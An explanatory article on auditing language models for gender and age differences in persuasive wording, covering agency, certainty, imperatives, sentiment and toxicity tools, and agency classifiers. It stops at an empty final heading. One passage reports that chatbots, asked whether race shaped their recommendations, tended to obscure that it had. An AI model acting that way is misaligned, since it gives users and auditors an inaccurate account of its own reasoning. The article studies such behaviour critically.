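# Measuring persuasion-related bias in generated text through agency, certainty and imperatives

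## What is persuasion-related bias in generated text?

Persuasion-related bias in generated text is a systematic difference in the persuasive wording a language model produces for readers from different groups. It can appear when someone asks a model for a persuasive message and mentions who will read it. Even if the requests are otherwise identical, the model may argue or urge differently for a man than for a woman, or for a student than for a pensioner.

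Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, give an example from Meta's Llama 3.3. Two prompts, identical except for the sibling's gender, asked for a message inviting the sender's sibling to join in learning a new language. The message to the brother calls a new language "a game-changer for our careers and travel experiences", proposes to "take on this challenge together" and tells him he will "gain a new skill". The message to the sister says "I'd love for you to join me", presents the lessons as a chance to "spend quality time together" and refers to an "exciting journey", without mentioning careers.

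Both messages are cheerful and friendly, and both promise that learning will be "more fun and motivating with a study buddy". But they give different reasons for saying yes. The message to the brother is mostly about what he could achieve, while the message to the sister is mostly about having company. Psychologists call these themes agency (acting, deciding, being in control) and communion (warmth, care and relationships).

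One pair of messages proves little, because a model chooses its words partly at random and will write something else if asked again. Researchers therefore run a bias audit. They write a prompt, change one demographic trait in it and nothing else, and collect many outputs for each version. They then score every output on some feature of its wording and compare the average scores of the groups. The difference between the averages is the gap. ("Bias audit" also has a legal use: New York City's Local Law 144, which *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites, requires such audits for automated hiring tools.)

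The method comes from social science. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names had a 50% higher callback rate than those with distinctly black-sounding names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to ChatGPT by generating answers to the same prompt under different stored user names. For one ambiguous request, ChatGPT sometimes suggested educational projects and sometimes engineering ones, and the mix varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed the word "5" in the request to "some", the mix became the same for both names. Because a result can depend on such a small change in wording, an audit needs many prompts as well as many outputs per prompt.

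### Agency, certainty and commands

Agency, certainty and imperatives are three features of wording that recur in this research. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) scored all three in climate and energy messages that models wrote for men, women and four age groups, then added the scores to form a Persuasion Bias Index.

Agency is the degree to which a text presents someone as acting, deciding and in control. The reader has high agency in "You lead the switch to solar power" and very little in "You wait for cheaper power". Modal certainty is how strongly a text states its claims. "Solar panels will lower your bills" is more certain than "Solar panels might lower your bills", where "might" is a hedge, a word that makes a claim less certain. The imperative mood is the grammatical form of a command, as in "Call your reps", which ends one of the messages in Islam's collection.

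A text can press for action without using an imperative. Pauli and colleagues print a message asking a male teacher to move a lesson outside that ends with "Would it be possible to consider holding our next class outdoors, sir?" This is a directive, an utterance that tries to get the reader to do something, but it is phrased as a polite question.

The three features do not always vary together. The sibling messages differ clearly in agency but hardly at all in certainty or imperatives, since both use "it'll be" and "let's". If anything, the brother's message is more hedged, because it describes a new language only as something that "can be" a game-changer for him.

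All of this is persuasive style, meaning wording meant to influence a reader, whether or not it succeeds. Persuasive effect is the measured change in a reader's belief, intention or behaviour. Text analysis alone cannot measure it, so researchers have to show the message to some people and compare them with others who saw something different. Pauli and colleagues define their subject as style and leave open which style works better. Islam acknowledges that the index does not capture changes in belief or behaviour. If an audit finds more commands in messages to men, those commands may persuade the men, annoy them or go unnoticed. Two messages with identical scores may also differ in effect because one gives a better reason.

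### Writing to someone and writing about someone

A campaign message is addressed to a member of a group, while a reference letter describes one, usually to somebody else. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the gender of the person being spoken to, the person being spoken about and the person speaking. It points out that people adjust their speech to their listener, to show solidarity or keep a distance, and that this is different from describing men and women differently.

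Their experiments support this. A classifier trained on text about men and women averaged 70% accuracy on new sentences about a man or a woman, but only 44% on sentences addressed to a man or a woman. A classifier trained on all the roles together reached 78% on the addressed sentences, so they did contain usable clues to gender, but different ones from those in sentences describing a person.

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked an early version of ChatGPT for reference letters for two 22-year-old students. It called Kelly a "well-liked member" of the academic community and Joseph a "natural leader". *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) reports the same pattern in biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, with larger gaps in text written by models than in text written by people.

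Such bias can hurt an applicant. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) analysed 624 real letters for applicants to eight junior faculty posts. Letters for women contained more communal adjectives and fewer agentic ones than letters for men, even after the researchers controlled for publications, honours and teaching experience. In a second study, communal wording was associated with lower hiring ratings. A later study of the same letters, *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, found that letters for women contained more "doubt raisers", a category that includes hedges, and that some types of doubt raiser hurt applicants of either gender.

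These findings about recommendation letters do not carry over to targeted messages, which a model writes for a reader with stated traits, because the same score means something different there. A hedge in a letter casts doubt on the applicant, while a hedge in a campaign message ("this could lower your bills") leaves the reader room to disagree and may simply be more honest. A command in a letter ("hire her") is directed at the committee, but in a targeted message it is directed at a member of the targeted group. High agency flatters the applicant in a letter, whereas in a message it can credit readers with power over their own lives or burden them with responsibility. Evidence that low-agency letters harm the people they describe therefore does not show that low-agency messages harm their readers.

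Eloundou and colleagues distinguish fairness towards the user of a chatbot from fairness towards people whom a system ranks, such as job applicants. The reader of a targeted message belongs to neither group. In the language-learning example, the sister receives a message that someone else prompted a chatbot to write, and she cannot tell from it that her gender was part of the request.

### Three meanings of "bias"

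Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of bias. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that there may be no unified definition, and argues that the real question is what people mean by "harmful". Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology for *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, in what way, or to whom. Research on targeted messages uses "bias" in at least three senses, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before.

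The weakest sense of "bias" is plain difference. Dinan and colleagues use the word in this statistical sense when they call text gender-biased if its wording lets a classifier guess gender better than chance. They warn that others reserve the word for objectionable disparities. The "Hey bro" that opens the brother's message already counts as bias in the statistical sense.

A stricter definition of bias requires the difference to follow a stereotype. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, a chatbot answers the same question by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Chance alone will sometimes produce this pair of answers and sometimes the reverse, so they count both and take the net rate. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for random English prompts, but for requests to write a story it rose above 2% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model they tested.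 Those figures come from ordinary chats in which a name was the only cue to gender. Stereotyped differences are much easier to find when the prompt states the reader's gender and asks for persuasion. Pauli and colleagues found them in all 13 models they tested.

The most demanding sense of bias requires that someone be disadvantaged. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, under which biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Researchers appeal to this sense far more often than they test it. Of the papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues also hold that demeaning or stereotyped portrayals are harmful in their own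 right, and anyone who agrees can object to the sister's message without showing that it disadvantaged her.

It is not obvious who loses from biased wording. Agentic wording is not always an advantage, even in hiring. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played the recruiter and rated candidates from 1 to 10 against job adverts. Female candidates averaged 7.53 when the advert used communal language and 6.72 when it used agentic language, while male candidates' scores did not change significantly. With targeted messages, it is even less clear who loses. The sister's message doesn't mention careers, so she loses information if careers matter to her. The brother gets a more forceful pitch, which critics could cite as evidence either that the model takes him more seriously or that it puts him under more pressure.

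### Is tailoring a service or a stereotype?

Good writers fit a message to its audience, and there is a case for letting models do the same. Islam grants that demographic targeting can make messages more relevant and engaging. Eloundou and colleagues note that personalisation by group can be defended in some contexts by its expected benefit to the user. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who mentions being Black when asking a chatbot which universities to consider. That student may want to hear about historically Black colleges.

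An untailored answer is not neutral either. When Kantharuban and colleagues removed all signs of race from their prompts, the chatbots' recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods were similar to those White users received, so a rule against tailoring would leave that default in place. Users of other races had to disclose more about themselves to get answers that fitted them.

In the same experiments, the chatbots also shifted their recommendations when users had given no sign of wanting it and had only mentioned something the model associated with a race, such as volunteering for a particular organisation. When asked afterwards whether race had played a part, the chatbots tended to obscure it. The tailored answers could also be very narrow, which suggests that some apparent personalisation is a model repeating the same few associations. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended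 to users who said they were Black held only 7.8% of the Black population of the cities in question, compared with over 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The objection is stronger for targeted messages because the reader has disclosed nothing, and the sender has described them, often in a single word. The word "female" doesn't indicate whether this particular sister would rather have quality time or a better job, so the model can only rely on what its training text associates with women. In another pair of messages from Pauli and colleagues, both arguing against a carbon tax, the version for women begins "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting" and goes on to the cost of groceries, while the version for men warns of job losses in male-dominated industries. Many women may find household costs the most relevant argument, but others will notice the assumption that the household budget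 is theirs to manage.

Pauli and colleagues accept that personalisation may be desirable, but warn that stereotyped differences could reinforce traditional gender roles. They did not measure whether that happens, and Islam did not measure whether targeted readers were better served. A small experiment would help answer the second question by showing both versions of a message to men and women, without saying whom each was written for, and asking which they would rather receive. If preferences do not differ by gender, tailoring by gender loses most of its justification.

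## What do sentiment and toxicity audits miss?

The messages to the brother and the sister in Pauli and colleagues' example are both cheerful and polite, so an audit that scored only those qualities would probably rate them equally. Islam makes this criticism more generally, arguing that existing bias audits rely mostly on sentiment, toxicity and the positive or negative polarity of words, and therefore overlook differences in how a message asserts control, obligation or action.

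The description fits much of the field. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on the toxicity tool Perspective API and found 61 papers that had used it to evaluate language models. But the description doesn't fit all audits. Before Islam's index appeared, Wan and colleagues had looked for words about leadership and warmth in reference letters, and Eloundou and colleagues had counted harmful stereotypes.

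### How a sentiment score works

Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or negative a text is. VADER, the tool Islam used, does this with a word list and a few rules. To build the list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations, and had ten people rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 items, dropping those with an average rating of zero and those the raters disagreed widely on. "Okay" is rated 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

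The program looks up each word of a text and adjusts its value for the words just before it. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out the adjustments. "Very" directly before a positive word adds 0.293, "somewhat" subtracts 0.293, and "not" multiplies the value by −0.74. The program then adds up the values. If the total is positive, each exclamation mark, up to four, adds another 0.292. A formula converts the total, *s*, into a score between −1 and 1:

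score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

Of two invented messages, the assertive one reads "Solar panels will be good for your home. Call an installer today." The hedged one reads "Solar panels might be good for your home. Perhaps you could call an installer." Suppose "good" is the only word in either message that VADER gives a value, and no other word is on its list of words that strengthen or weaken their neighbours. Both messages then total 1.9 and score 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.440. vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* gives the same result for "The book was good."

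Small edits that leave "will" and "might" in place change the score much more:

| Version | Total (*s*) | VADER score |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive message | 1.900 | 0.440 |
| Hedged message | 1.900 | 0.440 |
| Assertive message ending in an exclamation mark | 2.192 | 0.493 |
| Hedged message with "somewhat good" | 1.607 | 0.383 |
| Hedged message with "great" instead of "good" | 3.100 | 0.625 |

The certainty part of Islam's index compares the number of words like "will" with the number of words like "might". It would score these two messages +1 and −1, the opposite ends of its scale.

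Hutto and Gilbert built VADER to score sentiment, and it does this well. On tweets, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, almost as closely as an individual rater's did (0.888). It misses the difference between "will" and "might" because that difference has little to do with sentiment. VADER's word list leaves out words that raters find neither pleasant nor unpleasant, however much those words change the strength of a claim.

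Some hedges do lower VADER's sentiment score. In the examples from vaderSentiment, "good" scores 0.440 and "kind of good" scores 0.383. VADER has rules for hedges of degree, such as "kind of" and "somewhat", but not for hedges of likelihood, such as "might". A sentiment audit could therefore detect a model that described solar panels to women as "somewhat good". It would also report a gap if a model put more exclamation marks in messages to one group.

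The formula also flattens out towards 1, which makes long positive messages hard to tell apart. A text with one "great" scores 0.625, one with three scores 0.923 and one with four scores 0.955. Campaign messages tend to be full of positive words, so many of them will score near the top of the scale, where a real difference in positivity changes the score only slightly.

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how abusive a text is. The one researchers have used most is Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion", and it trained a model on comments that people had labelled. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and many researchers count a text as toxic if it scores above a cut-off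 such as 0.7. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the score has no direct real-world meaning, because it measures neither how severe a text is nor what share of people would object to it.

Neither solar message is rude, so both should have toxicity scores close to zero, as will most campaign messages from a mainstream model. If nearly every message in both groups scores close to zero, the gap between the groups will be small too, whatever else differs between them.

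Low scores are also partly a product of training. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the tool at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and to cut down on harmful training data. Hartmann and colleagues object to this double use. Developers who filter a model's training text with a tool and then score the model with the same tool cannot detect the tool's mistakes from the score.

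Perspective scores a text without any information about who is speaking or being addressed, and researchers have found that it systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. This matters for targeted messages because condescension often depends on background knowledge too. For example, the carbon-tax message about women and budgeting contains an unstated assumption but no rude words.

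The tool can also show a gap between messages that are equally polite. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic only because they named an identity. Targeted messages often name the reader's group, so an audit comparing messages written for gay and straight readers could be measuring how the classifier scores the word "gay". Comparing languages is even riskier. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

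Perspective's final day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still used Perspective to score the output of seven models, citing its "established credibility in academic research" while noting evidence of bias across languages and contexts.

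Once Jigsaw closes its Perspective API, nobody will be able to rerun a toxicity audit that depended on it. These audits were already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a benchmark's ranking of 37 language models changed.

The replacements for Perspective mostly measure similar things. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects that data's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into 13 fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are more flexible because the user writes the policy they apply. An auditor could write a policy about pressure or condescension instead of abuse, but would then have to show that the classifier applied it accurately. Perspective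 itself did badly on the related concept of incivility. Its best F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.33 against human judgements of tweets by members of the US Congress.

### Regard and HONEST

Islam also cites two measures designed specifically for social bias. Sheng, Chang and colleagues introduced "regard" in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019). They gave a language model the start of a sentence about a person from a particular group, let it write the rest, and had people label whether the result left a negative, neutral or positive impression of that person. They then trained a classifier on the labels. Regard can differ from sentiment. For example, "The whole town wept at her funeral" is sad but leaves a good impression of the woman.

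HONEST, which Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy published in 2021, also starts from unfinished sentences about people. It takes the words a model ranks as most likely to come next and looks them up in a list of hurtful words. The score is the share found on the list. If 40 of a model's 1,000 completions are on the list, the model scores 0.04.

Both measures improved on general sentiment because they concern the treatment of a particular group. But they apply to text *about* a member of the group, and a targeted message is written *to* one. "Call an installer today" expresses no opinion of the reader for regard to measure and contains no hurtful word for HONEST to count. A classifier trained on descriptions may also work poorly on messages, as Dinan and colleagues' gender classifier did.

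### Counting stereotyped words

An odds ratio shows whether a word is more typical of one set of texts than of another. In Islam's made-up example, "driven" accounts for 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women. The formula adds 1 to the counts to avoid dividing by zero, so the odds are 26 to 476 for men and 11 to 591 for women, a ratio of about 2.93. (The paper has 2.47, apparently a slip.) A ratio above 1 means the word is more typical of messages to men, and one below 1 means the reverse.

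Islam also applied the same calculation to nine whole categories of words, including leadership, ability and communal words. When the prompts stated only a gender, an age group and a position on energy, agentic words such as "confident" and "independent" were more typical of messages to men in all three models. The ratios were 4.03 for GPT-4o, 1.44 for Llama 3.3 and 4.20 for Mistral Large 2.1. Other categories were inconsistent across models. For example, words about ability were more typical of messages to women in GPT-4o (0.33) but of messages to men in Llama (2.66).

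These ratios come from 16 messages per model, eight to men and eight to women, and Islam treats them only as a diagnostic baseline. The age results from the same messages are harder to accept. Each ratio is supposed to compare one age group with the other three, yet for warm words all four groups have ratios above 1 in every model. The four groups can't all have more than their share of warm words, so this result must come from the added 1s, which have a large effect in so small a sample, or from an error in the calculation.

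Islam looked for the nouns and adjectives most typical of each gender in 440 messages per model, written from more detailed prompts. Llama's nouns for men include "man", "guy", "dude" and "bro", and its nouns for women include "sister", "girl", "lady" and "woman". These mostly show that the model addressed its readers by gender. Islam's category lists have the same weakness, since they include "guy" and "dude" as masculine words and "lady" and "girl" as feminine ones. The feminine list also contains "empower", even though Islam elsewhere describes high agency as empowerment.

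GPT-4o's list for men includes "trailblazer", "innovator" and "smart", while its list for women includes "comfort", "home" and "warm". All of these words are pleasant, so a sentiment score could rate the two sets of messages the same even though an odds ratio separates them. But word counts don't capture grammar. "You lead the way" and "Follow the people who lead" each contain one leadership word, but only the first describes the reader as leading.

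### Does the index measure something other than sentiment?

Islam tested whether the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), which adds up agency, certainty and imperatives, only measures sentiment. The test compared the PBI and VADER sentiment scores of all 440 messages from each model. A Pearson correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that one score could be predicted perfectly from the other, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The correlations were −0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral. Llama's correlation is statistically significant but very weak, with VADER accounting for about 1% of the variation in the PBI.

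So the PBI does not simply measure sentiment, at least as VADER defines it. The evidence is weaker for agency alone, because Islam could compare agency with VADER for only 70 of Llama's messages. The correlation was 0.20, but with so few messages the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.4.

However, a low correlation with sentiment does not show that the PBI measures persuasion, because random numbers would also have a low correlation with sentiment. Islam would need evidence that the index agrees with another measure of persuasion, such as readers' judgements of how much each message pressures them.

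The correlations also don't show whether a sentiment audit would have missed the gender gap. Suppose messages to men scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than messages to women on both the PBI and VADER, and the two scores were otherwise unrelated. (Islam's figures imply a gap of about 0.3 for GPT-4o's PBI.) The correlation across all the messages would be only about 0.02, yet an audit using VADER could find a gender gap as large as the PBI's. Comparing the average VADER score of messages to men with that of messages to women would test this directly. Islam does not report those averages, though calculating them would require no new data.

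### Emotion and formality

Other results in the same paper suggest that measures of tone can sometimes detect targeting. Islam ran some of the messages through GoEmotions, a classifier from Google that divides a text's tone among 27 emotions and a neutral category. The gender analysis covered two clean-energy themes, future generations and support for climate policy.

A scale that runs only from negative to positive can rate messages equally even when their emotions differ, because emotions such as approval and caring are both positive. In GPT-4o's messages about future generations, the average share for approval was 0.39 when writing to men and 0.31 when writing to women, while desire was 0.04 for men and 0.07 for women. Llama's messages on the same theme scored 0.15 for caring when written to men and 0.31 when written to women.

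Some of these differences may be accidental. Each theme had only 20 messages per gender from each model, and testing 28 categories in three models and two themes makes 168 comparisons. About eight of them would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Islam lists 25 results below that threshold, which is too many to dismiss easily, although the tests are not independent. Several of the 25 differences are also trivial, such as averages of 0.002 and 0.001 for sadness.

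GPT-4o's patriotic messages also differed by the audience's age, averaging 0.38 for admiration when written for people over 65 and 0.23 when written for young adults.

Islam also used a classifier to rate the formality of the texts. All three models wrote less formally to young adults than to older groups. Llama wrote more formally to women than to men, while the gender differences in GPT-4o and Mistral were not statistically significant. Llama's gender gap was larger in formality (roughly 0.31 standard deviations) than in the PBI (0.20), while GPT-4o's was smaller in formality (about 0.17) than in the PBI (0.30).

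An auditor with only the formality classifier would therefore have found the gender difference in Llama's messages more easily than one with only the PBI. But that auditor could not have told whether the messages to men were more insistent, because a formal message can be as insistent as a casual one.

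## How is agency measured in text?

Islam calculated the agency part of the PBI by looking up each message's verbs in a list. Other researchers train a language model to recognise agentic sentences. Both approaches borrow the idea of agency from psychology, but they define its opposite differently.

### Agency and communion

The psychologist David Bakan introduced the terms agency and communion in *The Duality of Human Existence* (1966). He used agency for people's tendency to assert themselves and master their surroundings, and communion for their tendency to join with others. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later showed in *Agency and Communion From the Perspective of Self Versus Others* (2007) that many of the words people use to describe character reduce to these two dimensions. Agentic traits, such as determination, mostly benefit the person who has them, while communal traits, such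 as kindness, mostly benefit other people. Participants cared more about agency in themselves and more about communion in others.

Agency and communion are separate dimensions, so a person can be high in both, like a head nurse who runs a ward firmly and comforts frightened patients, or low in both, like someone who sits alone all day doing nothing. The same is true of text. "Take charge of your family's health" presents the reader as having control and also appeals to care. Cutting "family's" would make the sentence less communal without making it more agentic.

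On a single scale from communion to agency, any added warmth would count as a loss of agency. The sister's message in Pauli and colleagues' example would score lower than the brother's, but the score would not show whether her message had more companionship, less achievement or both.

### A list of verbs

*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) presents a list of about 2,000 verbs with agency labels. A connotation frame records what a verb implies about the people involved. For example, somebody who "accepts" things sounds more passive than somebody who "assesses" them. A verb has high agency if it implies that its subject is powerful, decisive and able to push their own story forward. "Slice" is a high-agency verb, while "wait" and "obey" are low-agency verbs.

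The researchers separately labelled 1,700 verbs for power, which concerns the relation between a verb's subject and its object, whereas agency concerns only the subject. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man has less authority than the tribunal, and replacing "implored" with "demanded" reverses that.

Three crowdworkers rated each verb as high, moderate or low in agency. They saw the verb in a sentence with placeholders for people, such as "X rescued Y", so that gender could not influence their ratings.

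Pairs of raters chose the same label only 51% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.27. On this measure, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Sap and colleagues point out that agreement rises to 94% if "moderate" counts as agreeing with both "high" and "low", so raters seldom gave opposite answers. But this test is lenient, because a rater who always chose "moderate" would agree with everybody. More raters would have made the labels more stable. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2016) aggregated the responses of 15 annotators for an earlier set of frames.

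The placeholders also removed the context that some verbs depend on. Ježek (2025), in *Lexical vs. compositional Agency*, divides verbs into those that require an agent as their subject, those that do not, and those for which it depends on the rest of the sentence, such as whether it includes a word like "intentionally". "Cut" describes a decision in "You cut your emissions" but not in "The storm cut the power", yet a list can give the verb only one label.

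### What the list found in films

Sap and colleagues tested their list on 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters. They used a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, to find the verbs in the narration that had each character as their subject. Male characters had more high-agency verbs, even after the researchers controlled for the amount of text about each character. An increase of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs was associated with about 61% lower odds that the character was a woman, and the same increase in low-agency verbs with about 32% higher odds.

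They also analysed dialogue and found more hedges in women's lines and more imperatives in men's, so all three features that Islam later combined differed by gender in film scripts. But the dialogue analysis counted every verb a character spoke, regardless of who the verb's subject was. For example, a general who says "My men obey" is counted as using a low-agency verb, even though the line doesn't make the general seem passive.

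The researchers took these results as validation because the differences matched known gender stereotypes. This match is some evidence that the list captures something real. A more direct test would be to ask viewers how active and decisive each character seemed and compare their answers with the scores.

Scores from different kinds of text are also hard to compare. When Sap and colleagues scored Wikipedia plot summaries of Disney films, every princess had few low-agency verbs, because active verbs are common in plot summaries. They are probably common in campaign messages too, so an auditor can compare the scores of these messages with each other but not with those of biographies or letters.

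### Matching verbs to people

*Riveter* (Antoniak, Field et al., 2023) is a software package for this kind of analysis. It finds the people and things that a text mentions and links pronouns to them. It then identifies each verb's subject and object, looks up the verb and assigns a score of +1, 0 or −1. For agency, only the subject receives the score.

In "Irene slices the rope. The guard obeys. He waits", Riveter should count one high-agency verb for Irene and two low-agency verbs for the guard, because "he" refers to the guard. The package works only in English. Antoniak and colleagues tell users to check the word list against their own texts before relying on it, since a list made for films may not suit other material.

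### The agency ratio

Islam's agency score is a ratio. If *H* is the number of high-agency verbs in a message and *L* is the number of low-agency verbs, then

agency = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*)

The score is 1 if every counted verb has high agency, −1 if every one has low agency, and 0 if the two kinds are equally common. Verbs with moderate agency and verbs missing from the list don't affect the score.

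In the invented message "You slice your energy bill while your neighbours wait for cheaper power and obey their supplier," Sap and colleagues' labels mark "slice" as high agency and "wait" and "obey" as low agency, so the score is (1 − 2) / (1 + 2), or about −0.33. This score suggests a rather passive message, even though the reader is the subject only of "slice" and the neighbours are the subject of the other two verbs. If the auditor counted only the reader's verbs, the score would be 1.

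The ratio is unstable for short messages. With one counted verb, the score can only be 1 or −1, so changing that verb can flip it. With two, it can only be −1, 0 or 1. A reference letter with 30 counted verbs would give a much steadier score.

A message may also contain no counted verbs. "Lower bills, cleaner air, warmer homes" has no verbs, so *H* and *L* are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is undefined. This affected most of Llama's messages in Islam's study. An auditor can leave such messages out, but the remaining ones may not be typical of what the model writes. Scoring them as 0 instead makes a message with no evidence about agency look the same as one with an even balance.

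About 78% of the verbs in Sap and colleagues' list have high agency, 11% are neutral and 11% have low agency. A text that used every verb on the list once would score about 0.76, so a message that scores 0 has more low-agency verbs than ordinary language does. This doesn't affect a comparison between two groups, but describing positive scores as agentic and negative ones as passive is misleading.

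Negation also causes errors. "Don't wait" is common in advertising, and a simple count would record "wait" as a low-agency verb even though the writer is telling the reader to act.

### Training a classifier instead

The alternative to a word list is to train a language model on many sentences that people have labelled for agency. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang did this for texts that describe people. They argued that word lists miss agency expressed in words that are not on the list.

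To get enough examples, Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and asked a language model, GPT-3.5, to rewrite each one twice. One version was to be agentic, which they defined as more "achievement-oriented", and the other communal, meaning more "social or service-oriented". Two native English speakers then labelled every rewritten sentence as agentic, communal or neutral. Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences and settled the remaining labels by majority vote, counting the instruction given to GPT-3.5 as a third vote. The resulting Language Agency Classification dataset has 3,724 sentences.

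They trained several models on most of the sentences and kept 373 for testing (199 agentic and 174 communal). The best model was a version of BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. The table compares it with the older methods they tried and with two ways of choosing a label without using the sentence.

| Method | Correct answers out of 373 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "communal" every time | 174 | 46.65% |
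| Word lists (string matching) | 174 | 46.65% |
| Sentiment classifier | 195 | 52.28% |
| Answering "agentic" every time | 199 | 53.35% |
| Earlier classifier from Wan and colleagues | 248 | 66.49% |
| New BERT classifier | 342 | 91.69% |

The sentiment classifier did slightly worse than someone who always answered "agentic". This supports the point that sentiment and agency are different things.

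The word lists' score of 46.65% is exactly what a program would get by calling every sentence communal. The other accuracy measures that Wan and Chang report for string matching also fit this pattern to two decimal places, so the program apparently never labeled a sentence agentic. It probably found no listed words in most sentences and defaulted to "communal". If so, the score shows that the lists covered very few of these sentences, but not how accurate they are when a sentence contains a listed word. The lists also came from a different research group than Sap and colleagues' verbs, so the test doesn't show how well those verbs would have done.

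The 91.69% score also needs to be read with caution, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test sentences in response to the same request. A classifier can score well by learning how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to sound achievement-oriented, but human writers and other models may express agency differently. The annotators' agreement was very high, at 0.90 on Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect), but that figure also counts GPT-3.5's instruction as a rater and describes the dataset after the removal of ambiguous sentences, which are common in real messages.

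When Wan and Chang gave Llama 2 only a definition and an example of each category, it got 54.34% right, compared with 88.20% after training. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model might not need training.

The more basic problem is that the classifier labels every sentence either agentic or communal, which puts the two dimensions back on one scale. "Take charge of your family's health" is both, and "Call an installer today" is arguably neither, since it describes no achievement and expresses no care. Wan and Chang then subtract the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. A message with six agentic sentences and four communal ones would score 20. Adding two communal sentences would reduce the score to 0, although the six agentic sentences are still there.

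Low agency means waiting and obeying in Sap and colleagues' list, but helping and caring in Wan and Chang's dataset. If a model wrote more warmly to women than to men but credited both with equal control, the classifier could show an agency gap where the verb list showed none.

### BERTAgent

A newer tool avoids the forced choice. Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues (2025), in *BERTAgent*, trained a language model on texts that human coders had rated for how much agency they conveyed. It gives each sentence a score that reflects both the direction and the strength of its agency. BERTAgent's *Tutorial* lists scores for several dozen phrases, including these:

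| Phrase | Score |
|---|---|
| "hard working individual" | 0.44 |
| "hardly working individual" | −0.57 |
| "We are motivated" | 0.70 |
| "We are not motivated" | −0.80 |
| "this car runs on gasoline with lead" | −0.03 |
| "this politician runs for office and he will lead us" | 0.58 |
| "They submitted to his will" | −0.08 |
| "A marvelous decisionmaker" | 0.45 |
| "A bad decisionmaker" | −0.45 |

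Many word lists would score the first six phrases wrongly. BERTAgent separates "hard" from "hardly" and handles "not" correctly. It also gives "lead" the metal a score close to zero and the politician who will lead a high score. It does less well with "They submitted to his will", which describes people giving in but scores almost the same as "They submitted a paper" (0.04).

The last two phrases both describe someone who makes decisions, but replacing "marvelous" with "bad" reverses the score. This can be defended, because a person who decides badly has less control over what happens. But it means an agency gap in BERTAgent's scores could partly reflect a difference in how positive the messages are. In four validation studies, Nikadon and colleagues found that BERTAgent agreed better with other measures of agency than earlier tools did, and was easier to distinguish from measures of other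 things. An auditor could check whether sentiment explains an agency gap by scoring the same messages for sentiment and seeing whether the gap remains among equally positive ones.

BERTAgent works best on single sentences, so longer texts have to be split up. Its overall score combines the sentence scores, so positive and negative scores cancel out. In the tutorial, a text containing "Hard working individual" and "Hardly working individual" gets a total of 0. The tool also reports the positive and negative parts separately (0.21 each here), which distinguishes a mixed text from a neutral one. The agency ratio doesn't make this distinction.

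### Whose agency is it?

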